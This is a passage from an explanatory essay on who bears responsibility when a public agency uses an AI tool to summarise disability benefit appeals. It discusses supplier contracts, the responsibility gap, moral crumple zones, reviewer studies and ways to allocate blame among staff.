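| Storage of these records for as long as people can bring claims, and a copy when the contract ends | To keep the evidence if it changes supplier |
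| A duty on the supplier to answer questions from courts, regulators and affected people by a deadline | To meet its own deadlines |
| A cap high enough for realistic losses, and proof of insurance | To recover money if the supplier was at fault |

METI mentions that a buyer can also check whether the supplier is certified to an international standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how a company manages its AI. Certification may help to show that the buyer took reasonable care, but it doesn't prove it. The standard doesn't measure a particular tool's accuracy, so an agency would still need to know how often the tool leaves out a hospital stay.

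A small agency may be unable to change a large supplier's standard terms, but it can store the prompts, source pages and outputs itself, and choose a fixed model version if the supplier offers one. It can also run the same 50 old appeals through the service every month to see whether the summaries have changed. If the agency still could not explain a refusal to the person affected, it should not use the service for those decisions.

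## Who inside the organisation should answer, and is that fair?

A contract with the supplier can determine which organisation pays for a mistake, but it doesn't settle who inside the agency should explain it or take the blame. Because the employer often pays any compensation, deciding who answers within the agency mainly affects who has to face the appellant, who risks discipline and who must prevent a repeat. Organisations can easily leave all of this to the reviewer, because the reviewer's name is on the decision.

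### Control and knowledge

Moral responsibility usually requires both control and knowledge. A driver whose brakes fail without warning did not control the car, and a nurse who gives the wrong drug from a mislabelled bottle did not know what it contained. The nurse would still be responsible if the label had been obviously wrong.

Suppose the caseworker in the disability appeal had not noticed that the summary left out the hospital stay, and had refused the appeal. Formally, the caseworker met both conditions, because they could reject the summary and open the 240-page file. But if the agency expects them to review 60 summaries a day, they have only eight minutes for each. They may not know that the tool often misses dates in scanned letters. If rejecting summaries makes them miss a target, they also have less control than they appear to have.

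Both conditions can be met to different degrees. The caseworker has more control over this refusal than anyone else in the agency, but almost none over the choice of tool or the workload, so they may deserve some but not all of the blame for the refusal.

### The responsibility gap

With some machines, perhaps nobody meets the conditions. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts with how we ordinarily divide responsibility between the user and the manufacturer. If a candle burns normally and sets fire to the house, the person who lit it is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because people don't expect a candle to explode.

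Machines that learn while they operate do not fit this division. In one of Matthias's examples, the lifts in an office tower adjust to the movements of the people inside. One day an executive is stuck waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour and misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lifts had changed their own settings since installation, and the building's operator did not choose those settings. A system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so the mistake does not necessarily mean the lifts were badly built.

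Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which seemed unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap, in which harm occurs but it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible. Having an expert check every output would not solve the problem. One of Matthias's examples is software that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas without an experienced pathologist. If a pathologist could check every diagnosis, nobody would need the software. Offices, however, often have people who could do the checking, and use AI to save their time. But a full check may use up most of the time saved, so managers have a reason to ask for less checking.

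An agency can also use a fixed version of a language model, which doesn't learn from one case to the next and so is easier to test than Matthias's lifts. But the agency still cannot predict which summary will omit a decisive fact.

### Is there a gap if someone chose the tool?

One reply is that there is no gap in responsibility, because someone decided to use the machine. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the example of a person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin and cannot then blame the coin for the result.

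A machine's average performance guarantees nothing about a particular case, so Matthias thought that knowing it did not help. This is true for the caseworker, who has one file to decide, but less convincing for a director who decides how the agency will handle thousands of files. A caseworker who approves 60 summaries a day for 220 days a year approves 13,200. If 1% omit a decisive fact and the caseworker catches 40% of these, the caseworker will miss about 79 a year. The director can know roughly how many there will be, though not which appellants they will affect, and is responsible for accepting that number.

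The choice to use the tool therefore closes much of the responsibility gap. Nobody may deserve blame for a particular omission, for example if the agency had tested the tool well and given staff enough time. The agency would still owe the appellant an explanation and a corrected decision. Matthias mostly discussed moral and legal responsibility together, which hides these duties and makes the gap look larger than it is.

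The reply also assumes that whoever chose the tool understood it. Roorda argued that military commanders keep enough control over autonomous weapons if they follow NATO's procedures when deciding to use them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who discuss this argument, agree that a person can control a system without being present when it acts. But they doubt that commanders can assess everything such a decision involves, such as whether an enemy could tamper with the software. A director who has seen only a sales demonstration is in a similar position. If the director could have asked for test results and did not, they are responsible for their ignorance. If the supplier hid the results, the supplier bears much of the responsibility.

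Another reply is that professionals accept responsibility when they accept their role. American aviation rules, for example, make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft, however much of the flight the autopilot controls. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that pilots have a duty to check beforehand whether the aircraft will let them do their job. A pilot who skips this check and later cannot avoid a collision may be responsible because they did not check. But pilots must also rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, who may be responsible instead if they did their part badly.

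This reply is weaker for a caseworker who took the job before the agency bought the tool and had no chance to test it. Their role obliges them to check carefully and to speak up when they can't, but it does not make them responsible for errors they had no way to find.

### The moral crumple zone

In practice, people often blame someone who had little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

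One of Elish's main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. About two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident mainly to human error in a front-page headline. The operators had made a serious mistake, but the control room did not directly show the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. A clogged pipe had also been causing trouble for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

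The pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people, were in a position closer to that of an office reviewer. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly a plane they had mostly been monitoring. One of them raised the nose when lowering it would have ended the stall. The controls gave the two pilots no physical sign that they were working against each other. Airbus already knew that ice could block these sensors and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this plane. American news reports focused on the pilots.

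Elish also shows how safety rules can direct blame towards the operator. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot appears to be at fault. An agency creates the same problem if its policy requires staff to check every summary but their timetable doesn't give them enough time to do so. When an error gets through, the agency can point to the policy and blame the caseworker.

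Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a software error caused a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 to give several patients massive overdoses. The technicians could not see that anything was wrong, and blame fell on the manufacturer. Elish notes that the accidents became public only after months of investigation, whereas moral crumple zones tend to form soon after a highly publicised accident. An agency should therefore examine the tool and the working conditions before it holds an employee responsible.

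Elish's argument is about how the public assigns blame, mainly in the United States, and she does not establish how often this happens. Regulators can resist this pattern, as in the Victorian child protection case, where the regulator imposed the legal duties on the department rather than the worker.

### Tracking and tracing

An organisation can try to prevent both problems when it designs the work. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two conditions for "meaningful human control", a term from the debate on autonomous weapons, and intend them to apply to other systems too. Having a person in the loop is not enough to satisfy them, because that person may only be pressing a button when a light comes on.

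The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that matter to those reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but had learned to look for snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A benefits tool could fail in the same way if it recommended refusing a late appeal whenever the agency had sent several reminders. This might usually give the right result, but the tool would also recommend refusing someone who was in hospital when the reminders were sent.

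The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be able to understand what it can do and how it may affect others. The same person must understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. If one group has the knowledge and another accepts the responsibility, a gap can still appear. For example, programmers may know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to commanders, who accept it but overestimate the weapon.

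The same thing happens if the supplier's engineers know that the summarising tool misses dates in scanned letters, while the director who answers for it believes it reads everything. Even if a policy names the director as responsible, somebody still has to tell them about the weakness, in terms they can understand, while they can still act on it.

These conditions help establish who controls a system, but they do not guarantee that it treats people well. An agency that deliberately built a tool to refuse valid claims could meet both conditions, although meeting them would make it easier to identify who was to blame.

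### When do reviewers feel responsible?

Tracing requires people to recognise their own responsibility. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested whether a reviewer's sense of responsibility depends on how many options they have. The 274 participants in the analysis watched ten videos of an autonomous delivery drone getting into trouble, for example because of bad weather. For each video, they had up to seven seconds to choose one of the actions offered or reject them all.

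Every participant saw six actions, but a simulated AI greyed out those it classed as unsafe. Depending on the group, participants could select six, four, two or one. In the first nine flights, the AI always left the correct action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed with statements about their own responsibility and that of the AI and its developer.

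Participants with one selectable action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and felt that they had known less and contributed less to the outcome. Faas and colleagues found that felt responsibility did not differ significantly among the other three groups, so two options were enough to maintain it. Only the group with one option made significantly more accurate decisions. Participants in every group could also reject all the actions, but they rejected them all in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing so could not save the drone.

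Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between groups. The paper is inconsistent about ratings of the AI's responsibility. According to the abstract, these did not differ between groups, but the results include a difference between the group with one option and the group with six.

The participants were not trained overseers, the drone was simulated, and nothing real was at stake. People who had several options also made more mistakes in the earlier flights, so some may have felt more responsible because they had caused more crashes. The study did not ask about the organisation operating the drone, the party a caseworker might have the most reason to blame.

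People can also feel responsible without being responsible. In the last flight, participants could not have prevented the crash whether they had one option or six. Faas and colleagues warn that designers might exploit this by offering pseudo-choices, which keep people feeling responsible without letting them change the result. A reject button would be a pseudo-choice if it only sent the case back to the same tool for another summary with the same omission.

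### Workers who have to defend AI decisions

Some employees have to answer for decisions they cannot change. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 US workers about the AI and other automated decision systems they used at work. Six worked in healthcare, five in finance and five in jobs where a system allocated work or recommended decisions. The doctors could usually treat the AI as an assistant and make the final decision themselves. In finance, an automated system approved or refused loans, and bank staff had to explain the result to customers.

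Lee and colleagues call these employees "explainers-of-record". One banker said, "I'm the person sitting in front of the customer", although the system had made the decision. A loan officer had seen the system approve one customer and refuse a friend in a very similar situation, and could only apologise. Two branch managers thought the system had missed important circumstances in bankruptcies connected with medical insurance or natural disasters. They had few ways to add this information or change the result.

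A worker can also lose practical control over a decision while remaining formally free to overrule the AI. A recruitment director could depart from the AI's recommendation, but said that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". A caseworker in this position has to explain their decision only when they disagree with the AI, so the agency would learn a lot about why staff reject summaries and almost nothing about why they accept them.

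Lee and colleagues' 16 interviews cannot show how common these problems are, and they did not include customers or the managers who chose the systems. The researchers studied each kind of system mainly in one type of work, so some differences may have more to do with banking or medicine than with AI. But *The Moral Crumple Zone* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that a field study in banking, recruitment and biotechnology, published in *Harvard Business Review* in July 2026, also found workers having to defend AI decisions they had not made.

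### Three ways to allocate responsibility

**The person who signs** is the simplest choice. They are closest to the case and may be the only employee who could have caught the error before it did harm. The appellant also knows from the signature that a particular person has considered the evidence. If signing had no consequences, a careless reviewer would have less reason to open the file. Holding the signer responsible works well for a doctor or lawyer who chooses the tool, controls the time spent on each case and can refuse to rely on the output, but it works badly for an explainer-of-record.

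**A named senior owner**, such as a director, can stop the tool, hire staff, reduce the workload and demand information from the supplier. Making the director answer for errors gives them a reason to do these things before something goes wrong. It also makes it harder for the agency to shift the blame to a junior employee. The owner needs real authority, because a project manager who cannot stop the tool would also be taking the blame for other people's decisions.

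**Shared responsibility** best reflects the fact that many people contribute to a decision. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) argues that health organisations often fail to allocate responsibility clearly for designing, buying, validating, deploying, monitoring and correcting clinical AI. Giving each task to a particular person or team would match responsibility to control. The risk is that everyone can blame someone else, and the affected person has to work out whom to ask.

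Experts support both a named owner and shared responsibility. In September 2026, *MIT Sloan Management Review* and Boston Consulting Group asked 29 AI experts whether governance that treats AI agents as autonomous decision-makers will fail. According to SmarterArticles, 72% agreed that it will, 17% disagreed and 10% were neutral. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore warned that talking as if agents "decide" helps firms and governments avoid responsibility. Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University strongly disagreed that such governance necessarily fails. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management rejected it for high-stakes decisions but thought it might be fine for others.

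The article on the panel advised organisations to name an accountable person for every decision, but also to govern the whole system, including its developers and the organisation using it. SmarterArticles sees a tension between these recommendations, because naming someone is much easier than dividing duties in a way that works. The two are compatible if the named person has to explain what happened but does not automatically take the blame. The panel's views are not evidence that either arrangement prevents mistakes. MIT CISR's *Decision Rights, Autonomy, and Value in the Agentic AI Enterprise*, a research project on how companies use AI agents, notes that there is little evidence on how to divide decisions between people and AI.

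### A wrongful refusal under each allocation

Suppose the caseworker signs the refusal, and the appellant goes without the grant for five months before a tribunal overturns it. The agency investigates and finds that the supplier had warned in writing that the tool often missed dates in scanned letters, but the procurement officer had filed the warning without telling anyone. The operations manager had set the target of 60 summaries a day. The caseworker had asked in writing for more time, and the team leader had refused because of the backlog. Nobody had been checking the summaries against the original files.

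If the agency holds only the signing caseworker responsible, it can act quickly. The caseworker admits to the appellant that they did not read the consultants' letters, and receives a formal warning. But they cannot explain why the tool missed the hospital stay or why they had only eight minutes. The next day, their colleagues use the same tool under the same target. Other people whose hospital stays the tool missed still go without their grants, because nobody has a reason to reopen their cases. Staff also learn that asking for more time in writing will not protect them.

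If a senior owner answers, the director writes to the appellant, explains everything that happened and arranges payment of the missing money. The director can also suspend the tool for scanned letters and have staff reopen similar refusals. This is much more useful to the appellant and others in the same position. But it would be unfair to blame the director for everything, since the procurement officer never passed on the warning. The director might also use the letter to blame the caseworker for breaking the rule on checking summaries.

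Shared responsibility gives the most accurate account of who did what:

| Person | What they controlled | What they knew or could have found out | What they should answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement officer | Who received the supplier's warning | The tool often missed dates in scanned letters | Filing the warning without passing it on |
| Operations manager | The daily target | Eight minutes was too little to read the medical letters | Setting a target that ruled out a proper check |
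| Team leader | How to respond to the caseworker's request | The caseworker could not check the summaries properly | Refusing the request without raising the problem with the operations manager |
| Caseworker | Whether to sign this refusal | They had not read the letters | Signing as if they had checked the evidence |
| Director | Whether to use the tool and monitor its errors | Nobody was comparing summaries with files | Running the service without monitoring |

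Compensation has to add up to the appellant's loss, but blame has no fixed total, so two of these people can each be seriously at fault for the same refusal. The caseworker is less to blame than it first appeared, because they had reported the problem and their team leader had left it unsolved. But the caseworker is still at fault for signing a decision that depended on letters they had not read.

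If the agency relied on shared responsibility alone, the appellant might have to write to five people, each of whom could give only a partial explanation. The director should therefore answer to the appellant, and the agency should use the division of duties to decide who was at fault. The agency should write down that division before it starts using the tool. Otherwise the procurement officer can reasonably say that nobody asked them to pass on warnings.

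### What does the organisation owe a reviewer?

An organisation should not blame a reviewer for missing an error unless it gave them a fair chance to find it and act on it. The reviewer needs time and information to find the error, authority to refuse the output, and protection when they do.

Caseworkers need enough time for the review. If reading the medical letters and checking the dates takes 25 minutes, a caseworker can review about 19 summaries in an eight-hour day. Managers should time the review with real files and allow for breaks and difficult cases. Managers who want 60 summaries a day from the same caseworker are asking for a different, weaker check, and should be responsible for what it misses.

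**Information** includes the original file, the tool's known weaknesses and the rules that apply to the case. A radiologist interviewed by Lee and colleagues wanted the AI to warn when poor scan quality might limit its performance. The summarising tool could similarly mark pages it had trouble reading. Reviewers who have to explain decisions also need reasons they can pass on, and ideally an account of what would have changed the result. Without those reasons, they cannot help the appellant even if they understand the software.

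**Authority** means reviewers can correct the summary, ask for missing documents and stop the decision. They also need a way to record circumstances that the tool has no field for, such as a bankruptcy after a natural disaster. If the system offers only "approve" and "send back", the organisation should find out what happens to the cases reviewers send back. The organisation should also let reviewers report a repeated error to someone who can suspend the tool.

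**Protection** means that a reasonable refusal does not harm the reviewer's pay, targets or prospects. The agency could exclude time spent on rejected summaries from the target, and ask for brief reasons for a random sample of acceptances as well as rejections. It should also protect reviewers who turn out to be wrong, if they had a sensible reason. Otherwise, staff will still hesitate to refuse when they are unsure, which is when a second look is most useful.

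In return, the reviewer has to use the time they get, read the warnings and report conditions that make a proper check impossible. Hardy, in *The blame game*, recommends a "just culture", in which an organisation does not blame people for honest mistakes but holds them accountable for deliberate violations and gross negligence. A caseworker has no good excuse if they have 25 minutes, know about the problem with scanned letters and approve the summary after 40 seconds without opening the file.

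Many cases will be less clear. The agency can give several trained colleagues the same file and summary, with the same time limit, without telling them about the error. If most of them also miss the hospital stay, the working conditions or the tool are probably the main problem, and disciplining one caseworker will not prevent the next mistake. If nearly all of them notice it, the agency has more reason to ask what the original caseworker did differently.

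An agency that cannot meet these conditions should not use a reviewer's signature to suggest that someone has checked the evidence. Where the law allows, it should treat such decisions as automated and provide the safeguards that apply to them.
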